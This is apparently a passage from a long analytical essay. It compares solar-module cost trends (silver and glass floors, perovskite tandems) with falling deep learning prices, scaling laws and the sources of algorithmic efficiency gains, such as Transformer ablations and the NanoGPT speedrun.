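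Silver is a bigger obstacle. ITRPV projects that TOPCon cells will need 6.3 milligrams per watt in ten years, down from about 10. At the June 2026 price, that much silver would still cost 1.5 cents per watt. The solar industry used about 7,200 tonnes in 2025, which was 21% of the world's supply according to ITRPV and 17% according to the World Silver Survey. If annual shipments doubled and every cell used 6.3 milligrams per watt, the industry would need almost a quarter more silver than it does now, which could push the price up further.

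Copper is much cheaper than silver, and some heterojunction manufacturers already use it in their contacts. Copper plating, another way to replace silver, has not yet reached significant mass production. The US Department of Energy's *Project Profile* of Trancik's research recommends supporting modules made from plentiful materials, so that growing demand doesn't raise their cost.

The cost of glass, frames and plastics depends on a module's area. At 23.5% efficiency, each dollar spent per square metre adds about 0.43 cents per watt. Manufacturers can make the glass thinner only while it still protects the cells from hail and wind, and reports of widespread module failures suggest that some may already have made it too thin.

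Suppose, as a rough illustration rather than a measured limit, that glass, frames, plastics and cables can never cost less than $8 per square metre. At 26.3% efficiency, they would cost 3.0 cents per watt. Adding 1.5 cents for silver and 0.6 cents for silicon brings the total to 5.1 cents, before any spending on factories or wages. A 26% experience curve starting from 9 cents would reach that level in less than two doublings, or about 12 years at the 2025 rate of shipments.

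If copper replaced the silver at negligible cost, the total would drop to 3.6 cents and the curve could continue for more than another doubling. Material floors are less rigid than the efficiency limit because they depend on commodity prices, and engineers can sometimes lower them by replacing a single material.

### Tandem cells

Engineers can exceed silicon's efficiency limit by stacking a second cell on top of a silicon cell. The leading candidates for the top cell are perovskites, a family of crystalline compounds that manufacturers can deposit as a thin film. The perovskite absorbs most of the visible light and turns it into current at a higher voltage than silicon can, so less energy is lost as heat. Infrared light passes through to the silicon. Ziar puts the theoretical efficiency limit for silicon with a second material on top at 42.8%.

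In July 2026, LONGi announced a tandem cell with an efficiency of 35.5%. The European Solar Test Installation, a public laboratory, certified the result. The company's record had been 33.9% in November 2023, according to PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*, so the record rose by about 0.6 percentage points a year. LONGi didn't disclose the new cell's area, according to pv magazine's *Longi sets new world record with 35.5%-efficient perovskite-silicon tandem cell* (2026). The area matters because a uniform film is harder to deposit over a large surface.

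Results for larger devices are more relevant to manufacturing. LONGi (2026) reports efficiencies of 34.3% for a cell of 261 square centimetres, about four-fifths the area of a common commercial wafer, and 31.4% for its best tandem module. Both exceed the 29.4% limit for silicon alone.

The table compares possible efficiencies with today's 23.5% modules, assuming no change in cost per square metre.

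| Module efficiency | Cut in cost per watt | Equivalent doublings at a 26% learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 26.3%, silicon in ten years (ITRPV) | 11% | 0.4 |
| 27.4%, tandem in 2028 (ITRPV) | 14% | 0.5 |
| 29.4%, limit for a silicon cell | 20% | 0.7 |
| 42.8%, limit for a tandem on silicon | 45% | 2.0 |

Even a perfect tandem would lower the cost per watt by only as much as two doublings of cumulative production do. Switching to tandems could extend the trend for some years, but not for decades unless modules also kept getting cheaper per square metre.

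The added layer can't cost much either. A 27.4% efficient module produces 17% more power than a 23.5% one. The 23.5% module costs $21 per square metre, so manufacturers would lose the whole advantage in cost per watt if the perovskite, its contacts and any extra breakage or sealing added more than about $3.50 per square metre. Buyers might accept a somewhat higher price per watt because they would save on installation.

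Durability is the main uncertainty. A perovskite top cell usually contains both iodine and bromine, which tend to separate under prolonged light, lowering the voltage. Xinhua's *Solar cell developed by China sets world efficiency record* (2026) describes a cell in which an additive slowed this separation. The cell kept 90% of its initial efficiency after 625 hours of continuous light. Its bottom cell was organic, not silicon, so the result doesn't directly show how long silicon tandems will last. A sunny site receives the equivalent of about 2,000 hours of full sunlight a year, so if the test light was that strong, the test covered only about four months of a module's 20-to-25-year warranty.

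Oxford PV, which has a factory in Germany, sold the first commercial tandem modules in 2024. ITRPV's contributors expect mass production to begin around 2027, although earlier roadmaps often misjudged the timing of new cell designs. In TaiyangNews' *Single-Junction Limits And The Path To Tandems*, Jochen Rentsch of Fraunhofer ISE describes tandems as the next logical step for exceeding 30% efficiency. Higher efficiency gives manufacturers a reason to want tandems, but it doesn't show that they can make them cheap and durable enough.

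### Replacing silicon or adding to it

The case for calling tandems a new paradigm is stronger than it was for PERC or TOPCon, because perovskite would be a second light-absorbing material and would supply most of the power. In the usual design the same current flows through both cells, so each cell's share of the power depends on its voltage. The perovskite contributes about 1.2 volts and the silicon about 0.7, so the perovskite's share is more than 60%. Engineers would also have to pay more attention to lifetime.

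Existing factories would remain useful, however, because tandem manufacturers would still need polysilicon, ingots, wafers and most of a silicon cell line. Researchers in Singapore and the manufacturer JinkoSolar built a 32.76%-efficient tandem cell on a TOPCon cell, according to pv magazine's *JinkoSolar achieves 32.76% efficiency in perovskite-TOPCon tandem solar cell* (2026). JinkoSolar and LONGi are among the largest makers of ordinary silicon modules, so the leading companies are developing tandems themselves. Tushman and Anderson would probably class tandems as an advance that builds on existing skills, although depositing perovskite has more in common with thin-film production.

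Evenson and Kislev's model may offer a way to combine these views. Perovskite research has opened a new set of possibilities for the top cell, while engineers can continue their search for cheaper wafers, glass and contacts. For the industry as a whole, a tandem is therefore closer to an extension of silicon than a replacement for it. Perovskite modules without silicon would be closer to a replacement, because their manufacturers would not need ingots, wafers or saws.

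## Deep learning's price and performance trends compared with solar's

A deep learning system is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers run the network on examples, measure its errors, and repeatedly adjust the parameters slightly to reduce those errors. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic done during training. Developers sell access to the finished model, usually at a price per million tokens it reads or writes.

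### The fixed-product problem

A watt-peak from 1976 and one from 2025 are nearly the same product, although the newer panel is smaller and lasts longer. Analysts can therefore put fifty years of module prices on one chart, but they can't do the same with token prices because the models improve as prices fall. In late 2021, GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens and scored 43.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. By March 2023, less than sixteen months later, GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $2, a thirtieth of the price, and scored 68%.

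The number of tokens matters as well:

price per task = price per token × tokens per task.

A low price per token doesn't make a model cheap to use if it needs thousands of tokens, just as a low price per square metre doesn't make a solar panel good value if it produces little power. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, can cost less per token than older models but more per question.

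The nearest equivalent to a watt in deep learning is a fixed level of performance, such as a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. An analyst tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches this score at each date.

A fixed score is a less reliable unit than a watt because test questions can leak into a model's training data, a problem that solar panel testing doesn't have. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) examined ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Six of the nine that he could test behaved differently for models released in different years. Leaked questions would cause this, but other differences between the models could also explain it.

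High scores also don't guarantee useful work. In November 2026, Kelly Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its capability index, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page.

Frontier scores, the best results of any model at a given date, have no close counterpart in solar. The nearest is the record for module efficiency, but a customer who wanted more solar power in 1980 could buy more panels, while buying more GPT-3 tokens in 2021 wouldn't have produced the answers of a 2026 model. We can't convert frontier scores into a fall in price because they partly measure abilities that weren't previously for sale at any price.

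### What scaling laws measure

The best-known straight lines in deep learning are scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token. When they increased the model size and the amount of data together in the best proportion, the loss followed

L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05,

where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05) = 0.966, so it falls by about 3.4%. Halving it takes twenty doublings, or about a million times as much compute.

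Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. At a loss of 2, the typical probability is e^(−2), or 13.5%. Reducing the loss by 3.4% raises that probability to 14.5%. We can't tell from the loss alone how this seemingly small gain affects a model's ability to write software or solve equations.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data. They fitted the formula

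L = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues used roughly the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. With the 2020 exponent, a reduction of that size would have taken most of a doubling in compute.

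The loss cannot fall below 1.69, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. This floor makes up 87% of Chinchilla's loss. The percentage gain per doubling therefore shrinks as models improve, as with a floor under module costs.

An experience curve looks similar to a scaling law on a chart, but it includes changes in method. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of different sizes within a short period, using essentially one method. The points on the solar curve come from different years, when manufacturers used different saws, crystals and cell architectures. The closest solar counterpart of a scaling law is the plant-size term in the cost model of Kavlak and colleagues, which describes how cost changes when a factory grows and everything else stays the same. Chinchilla's improvement on Gopher came from changing the method, so it is more like a point further along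 an experience curve.

The gap between the 3.4% and solar's 26% therefore doesn't show that deep learning improves slowly. A scaling law measures how much developers gain by making the current method bigger, not how quickly they find better methods or how long they can afford to keep scaling. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the cost of training frontier models has been rising by a factor of 3.5 a year.

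### How fast the price of a fixed performance has fallen

Everyone who has measured the price per token of a fixed level of performance has found that it fell, but their estimates of the decline range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year.

The highest estimates come from Epoch AI, which looked at six benchmarks over about three years. The price per token of models that match GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. For other milestones, the factor ranged from 9 to 900. The fastest declines were also the most recent, so there has been the least time to see whether they last.

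Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, counted tokens as well as their price. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the price of the cheapest provider. They then fitted

ln(price of running the test) = a + b × (score) − c × t,

where the score is on a logistic scale and t is time in years. At a constant score, the price falls by a factor of e^c each year. Their main sample contains only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, since these are the ones a cost-conscious buyer would choose.

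| Benchmark | Yearly price fall | 90% range | All models, including uncompetitive ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 times |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year from April 2024 to November 2025. The software result comes from only 13 data points and is consistent with no fall. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Epoch AI's mainly to the extra tokens that newer models use, a later starting date and a larger sample of models.

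Part of the fall came from thinner profit margins, as it did in solar. Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so providers of these models have little room for a mark-up. Prices for these models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on both GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test. The cost of using chips also fell by about 30% a year for the same performance. After adjusting for this, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data. The estimate is sensitive to which models are included. If uncompetitive open-weight models are included, the price on GPQA Diamond falls by a factor of only 1.2 a year before the hardware adjustment, and the range around that figure includes a price rise.

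Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given performance on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter from 2023, or 13-fold a year. In the most striking but less representative example, the cost of reaching 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents a question with a model in OpenAI's o3 series in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a Turkish newspaper report. That is a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year.

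### Why one index shows a much slower fall

Zhu used methods closer to those of a national statistics office. He estimated each model's capability from thousands of benchmark scores, then used the posted prices of the models on sale to calculate how the price of constant capability had changed. From January 2025 to July 2026, it fell by about 40% a year (0.51 on a natural-log scale), a factor of only 1.7. Other ways of handling errors in the capability scores, and leaving out the six suspect benchmarks, give annual factors between 1.4 and 2.4.

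His index covers the whole market, including old models that are still listed even though better ones cost the same or less. Solar statisticians would get a similar result if they gave unsold panels from five years ago the same weight as this year's best sellers. Models that stayed on the list barely changed in price, and the whole decline came from new models that offered more capability for similar money.

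The measured price decline seems to depend heavily on which models people buy. For 56 models with usage data from one marketplace in 2025, the quality-adjusted price fell by a factor of about 7, or about 21 when Zhu weighted models by the number of tokens customers used. These figures are closer to those in the other studies, but the sample is small and covers one year.

Averaging over neglected models can explain only part of the gap, because even the price of the cheapest listing above a fixed capability level fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year in Zhu's data, depending on the level. Timing may explain some of the rest. Two months in 2025 account for half of the fall in Zhu's main index, and the index didn't fall from January to July 2026. A study that began in 2023 would give those seven months much less weight.

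Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, the most direct equivalent of the price per watt, but couldn't establish whether it rose or fell. He had to assume that each model had always used as many tokens per task as it did in the summer of 2026. An earlier version of the paper reported that the price per task fell, but he has withdrawn that result.

| Source | Product | Period | Yearly price fall |
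|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | a token at a fixed score | about three years to 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
| Roodman | a test question at a fixed score | since 2023 | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | a whole test at a fixed score | 2024–2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | a token at constant capability | January 2025–July 2026 | 1.7 times |
| Lafond and colleagues | a watt of solar module | 41 years | 1.13 times |

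Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that, on a log scale, AI prices have fallen 4 times as fast as prices for DNA sequencing, 6 times as fast as for computing, and 18 times as fast as for lithium batteries. The same calculation for solar gives a ratio of about 21 (ln 13 ÷ 0.121). Even with Zhu's much lower estimate, AI prices have fallen about 4 times as fast as module prices.

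However, the record of AI prices is much shorter than solar's. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that Epoch AI tracked AI prices only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier years. Three years of prices can show a rapid decline, but are too few to establish a long-term one.

### The fall per doubling

The speeds differ partly because the two industries have grown at different rates. Cumulative solar production doubled about 0.46 times a year in Lafond and colleagues' data, and 0.49 times a year in Our World in Data's figures for 1976 to 2019. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, or 2.32 doublings a year (log₂ 5). Training compute has therefore doubled about five times as often as cumulative solar production.

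If the price falls by a factor F in a year with d doublings, the fall per doubling is

1 − F^(−1/d).

A fivefold price fall over 2.32 doublings is a 50% fall per doubling, and a tenfold fall is 63% per doubling. The calculation could also use the total computing power of all AI chips sold. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued steadily, the cumulative total would eventually grow at the same rate, or 1.32 doublings a year.

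| Yearly price fall | Fall per doubling of training compute | Fall per doubling of chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (Zhu) | 20% | 32% |
| 5 times (Gundlach and colleagues, low) | 50% | 70% |
| 10 times (Gundlach and colleagues, high) | 63% | 83% |
| 13 times (Roodman) | 67% | 86% |

The corresponding figure for solar is 23%. Zhu's price index combined with training compute gives almost the same rate as Swanson's law, but the match is a coincidence between two uncertain numbers. The result can range from 20% to 86% depending on the choice of price series and input.

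None of these percentages is a learning rate in Wright's sense, because training compute isn't cumulative output. It measures the size of the largest training runs, which a developer could double without selling any tokens. The cheapest models that match an older level of performance are also usually much smaller than the frontier models whose compute Epoch AI counts. Chip sales are a little closer to cumulative production, but chips are equipment for producing answers, and they are used to train models as well as run them.

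Sahal's result implies that a steady fall in AI prices per doubling wouldn't show that experience causes the fall. Three years of data are probably too few to separate the effect of experience from that of time.

A proper experience curve for AI would compare the price of a fixed level of performance with the total amount of it customers had bought. AI has no established curve like this, partly because providers don't routinely report sales by level of performance. Such a curve might help explain why prices fall at such different rates. In the data of Gundlach and colleagues, the price of the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 31 a year, and the price of the lowest by a factor of only 1.7. According to Yeniçağ, Roodman's price decline slows from 66% a quarter at first to 32% after two years.

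Wright's law would predict this kind of slowdown if prices depended on experience with each level of performance. Suppose customers buy the same amount of a new performance level every month. Cumulative sales double 3.6 times between the end of the first month and the end of the first year, then once during the second year. With a constant learning rate, the price would fall much faster in the first year than in the second. But the same slowdown would appear if each level had its own S-curve, or if the first providers charged high margins until competitors arrived.

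An analyst who extends the yearly price decline for a newly reached deep learning ability over ten years is probably making a mistake. Solar forecasters can avoid this mistake because cumulative solar production was already large by the time most forecasts began.

### The faster rise of the capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, with the best score rising about 90% faster after that date than before. If the April date is right, the acceleration began before the first reasoning models came out, so they couldn't have started it. But five months is a small difference for a score that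 rises only when someone releases a better model, and reasoning models could still account for most of the later gains.

Faster growth in training compute doesn't seem to explain the bend, because Epoch AI finds a single trend of fivefold annual growth since 2020. Growth in the computing power of new chips slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 2023 surge may still have contributed to the bend later, since developers need time to install chips and train models on them.

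A report by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. The disagreement is over whether those models made AI better at a given cost or let customers get better answers by paying for more tokens.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued for the second explanation. Developers produce reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever worked. According to Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Ord argues that this training helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. He estimates that developers need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computation per answer. The reply accepts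 that this is a useful way to look at the problem, but objects that the data are limited and that the cost of any given capability soon falls.

Prices provide some support for Ord. The cost of running the record-setting model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year on the three benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues studied, even as older levels of performance became cheaper. On GPQA Diamond, the record rose 48% faster than scores did at a constant price, but the difference was only 14% on mathematics and 12% on software. The GPQA figure is weak evidence that spending caused the gains, because it compares two different groups of models. There are also only seven record-setters, and controlling for price among them does not change the trend.

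Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined how long a task AI can complete for a small fraction of what a person would cost. With limits ranging from a quarter to one thirty-second of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete still doubled about every three months. This suggests that higher spending wasn't the main source of progress on that measure. The two findings are compatible if reasoning training made models more efficient at long tasks while science questions benefited more from extra tokens.

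Solar's price per watt already accounts for the cost of higher efficiency, while charts of frontier AI scores don't account for the cost of higher scores.

### What a bend can reveal

The scale itself could also cause part of the bend. Unlike a difference in dollars per watt, the distance between two scores on a capability index depends on which benchmarks link them and how the analyst fits the statistical model. If the benchmarks that separate recent AI models stretch the upper part of the scale, steady progress will look like acceleration.

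Zhu shows how large this effect can be. When he left out the six suspect benchmarks, his ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 with the original. But in one version of the calculation, the yearly price decline fell from 0.89 to 0.38 on the log scale because the distances between models had changed. His scale differs from Epoch AI's index, though the two have a correlation of 0.93. Epoch AI switched to a new statistical model for the index in November 2026, partly to estimate uncertainty better. The acceleration appears on several separate measures, which makes it less likely that the bend is due purely to the choice of scale.

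The decline in solar prices has also accelerated. Prices fell by almost 18% a year from 2013 to 2024, compared with a long-run average of about 11%. On a log scale, that is an acceleration of about 60%, not far below the 90% acceleration in Epoch AI's earlier analysis. The industry did not move away from crystalline silicon during this period, and overcapacity caused some of the acceleration.

Manufacturers' switch from PERC to TOPCon had too small an effect on prices to notice in the price record. Replacing a major design therefore doesn't always bend the price trend, and the trend can also bend without a change of paradigm.

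The date and size of a bend in a trend can still rule out some explanations. A cause that began after the trend changed can't have started the change, and an 8% improvement can't have doubled the rate of progress for two years. But we can't tell from either the date or the size whether a new method belongs to the old paradigm. Reasoning training could explain the whole bend in the capability index and still be an improvement to existing neural networks. A new network design could also replace its predecessor without changing the trend.

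## Experiments on where deep learning's efficiency gains came from

No single variable in the solar cost model accounted for more than about a fifth of the cost decline from 1980 to 2012, measured on a log scale. Researchers have begun to divide up deep learning's progress in a similar way. They study algorithmic efficiency instead of cost per watt. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance, so a method that needs a tenth as much compute as an older one is ten times as efficient.

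### The size of the gain

The early studies estimated only the total efficiency gain. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. They also cited Grace's 2013 review of chess, Go and several other computing problems, where improvements tended to be incremental and followed a fairly smooth curve.

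Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute language models need to reach a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They estimated an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

Ho and colleagues reached that figure by comparing hundreds of published models and crediting better methods with whatever improvement growth in scale didn't explain, so it doesn't show which methods mattered. The estimate also relies on the doubtful assumption, which Anson Ho describes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

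Ho has another reason to be suspicious of such numbers. His own best guess is that efficiency has grown tenfold a year in recent years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's methods should be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain.

### Removing one improvement at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran ablations, experiments that remove or reverse one component of a system to measure its contribution. Gundlach also led the study of AI prices described earlier. The team started with a small modern language model of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time, usually with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

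| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position, instead of the 2017 method | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 times |
| A simpler formula for rescaling signals | 1.09 times |
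| Different schedules for the size of parameter adjustments | less than 1.05 times |

None of these changes doubles efficiency, and together they achieve less than the individual figures suggest. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four post-2017 improvements at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the separate results gives 3.55. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in the original. Because the components of a finished design suit one another, removing one can exaggerate its contribution. The solar attribution had a similar problem, because the value of higher efficiency depended on which other improvements had already happened.

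### Transformers and the networks they replaced

The largest change was the Transformer, introduced in 2017. Until then, leading language models were often long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which processed text one token at a time and carried forward a running summary of earlier tokens. A Transformer instead uses a mechanism called attention to process each token with information taken directly from the tokens before it. Nearly all current language models are Transformers.

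Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at many sizes on the same text, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. They assumed that no model could get below a loss of 1.9. The remaining loss followed a scaling law for each design:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where C is training compute, A is a constant, and α is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM's loss kept falling as compute increased, but more slowly.

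If the two networks have to reach the same loss, the LSTM's compute must grow in proportion to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067, or 1.39. The ratio between them therefore grows as

C^0.39,

so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to get within 3.4 of the minimum loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5.

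A Transformer with 2017-style components had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to the modern 0.093, and changing the method of adjusting parameters hardly affected the exponent. So these later refinements save roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, their figure for a typical training budget in 2023. They added the gain from rebalancing model size and training data, the change that produced Chinchilla. They also included a published estimate for mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network processes each token. The last column of the table gives each change's share of the logarithm of the total gain.

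| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

The Transformer's share is

ln 352 ÷ ln 3,360 = 5.86 ÷ 8.12 ≈ 72%.

Higher module efficiency accounted for about 20% of the solar decline on the same scale. This comparison understates the difference, because solar's 20% combines many inventions, including better crystals, finer contacts and several cell architectures, while the Transformer is a single design.

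### How much of the concentration comes from scale

The Transformer's 72% share depends on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, according to Epoch AI, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curve by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger and held the loss measured at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. If the other contributions stay the same, the Transformer's share ranges from 63% to 78%, so it is much less sensitive to the extrapolation than the total gain is.

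The Transformer's share of the total efficiency gain depends on what the total includes. Gundlach and colleagues left out better training data and better tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, because the estimates were too uncertain. They estimated a gain of up to threefold from data and about 1.6-fold from tokenizers. Including both would raise the total to about 16,000-fold and lower the Transformer's share to 61%.

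At the smallest scale, the gains are much less concentrated. All the tested changes together give a 7.9-fold gain, and adding the estimates for data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts brings the total to about 76-fold. The post-2017 changes account for a factor of 1.33 of the 7.9, which leaves a factor of 5.9 for the switch to the Transformer, or 41% of the 76-fold total on a log scale. That share falls to about 19% if we use individual training runs instead of fitted curves. Deep learning's gains at small scale may therefore be spread almost as widely as solar's.

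The 352-fold gain is also measured against an LSTM that nobody would have built, because matching a typical 2023 model would have taken thousands of times that model's compute. A comparable solar estimate would be based on what today's modules would cost if manufacturers had made them all in copies of a 1980 factory.

Gundlach and colleagues show that measured efficiency gains depend on the baseline. If developers trained ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without inventing anything new, their methods would appear to get 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. The same methods would stay twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. Part of what Ho and colleagues measured as a steady flow of better algorithms could therefore be the Transformer's growing advantage as developers used more compute.

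### Better training data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, studied the years after the switch. They trained models that combined published designs with public collections of training text, both from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better designs improved it 3.7-fold.

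The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, people building these collections were drawing on scrapes of the whole web and training a separate model to pick out the most useful pages. This work is more like purifying polysilicon than redesigning a solar cell.

The gains didn't fully multiply here either. Together, the newer data and design improved efficiency by 57% a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold product of the separate gains.

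GPT-2, the oldest design in the comparison, was already a Transformer, so the result shows where gains came from between changes of architecture and doesn't contradict the Transformer's 72%. Patel and Han caution that small models benefit most from carefully filtered text, while larger models may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think that compute efficiency understates the value of design work, much of which made it possible to train larger models without instability or running out of memory.

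Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so the saving applies only to reproducing abilities that a larger model already has. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, argues that distillation also explains most of the yearly fall in the cost of running a model at a given level of performance.

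### Speed records for a small model

The best evidence for many small gains comes from a public competition, the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants race to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting point was a replication of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The competition's code repository, Keller Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), lists the changes behind each record.

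By March 2026, 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes over 77 records, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The first record is the 45-minute baseline, so the other 76 gave a 31-fold speedup, with an average time saving of a little over 4% each. These were the largest steps among the first 21 records:

| Record | Main change | Minutes, before and after | Speedup | Share of the total on a log scale |
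|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | New activation function, normalisation inside attention and two other changes | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47 times | 11% |
| 2 | Tuned learning rate and rotary position encoding | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43 times | 10% |
| 12 | A new software library for attention over long texts | 7.2 to 5.03 | 1.43 times | 10% |
| 9 | Extra connections between layers and two smaller changes | 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32 times | 8% |
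| 3 | Muon, a new method of adjusting parameters | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26 times | 7% |

These five steps account for almost half of the total speedup on a log scale, but none accounts for more than 11%, and several combine unrelated changes. Later progress was even more gradual. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from one period, each saving between half a second and four seconds, for a total of about 28 seconds.

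METR classified each record by how original it was, with help from an AI coding assistant. Shallow and moderate ideas gave a 21-fold speedup, or 89% of the total on a log scale. Deeper ideas gave only about 1.5-fold, though they appeared throughout the competition and some had wider uses. Developers have since used Muon, for example, to train much larger models, including Kimi K2.

Since March, human contestants have cut the time to 79.7 seconds, and the AI developer Recursive says its automated system then cut it to 77.5 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*. The total speedup is now about 35-fold.

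Some of these gains wouldn't count as algorithmic efficiency in the study by Gundlach and colleagues, because they come from using less precise arithmetic or moving data around the chips faster, which saves time without reducing the number of operations. Contestants also began with an old recipe, and many early records came from adopting techniques that other developers already used. METR estimates that imported ideas gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas threefold, and ideas invented in the competition 1.6-fold.

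The gains may also be smaller for larger models. By October 2024, contestants had made training about 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the baseline. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with that version of the code matched GPT-2's performance on one benchmark for $233, compared with $576 for the baseline, a gain of only 2.5-fold.

Still, the speedrun exposes a weakness in the case that the gains were concentrated. Gundlach and colleagues tested only a handful of refinements, so they could have missed dozens of others that each save a few per cent. Their estimate falls short of the 22,000-fold gain by a factor of 6.5, and they list a long tail of untested innovations as one possible reason. If those innovations explained the entire gap, the Transformer's share would fall to 59%, which is still about three times the largest share of any variable in solar.

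The speedrun shows that engineers can find dozens of compounding improvements within one architecture. It can't show how much switching architectures matters, because it started from a Transformer at a fixed small size. The scaling experiments suggest that one change of architecture raised efficiency more than all of those improvements did when developers had enough compute.

### Reasoning training as a possible switch

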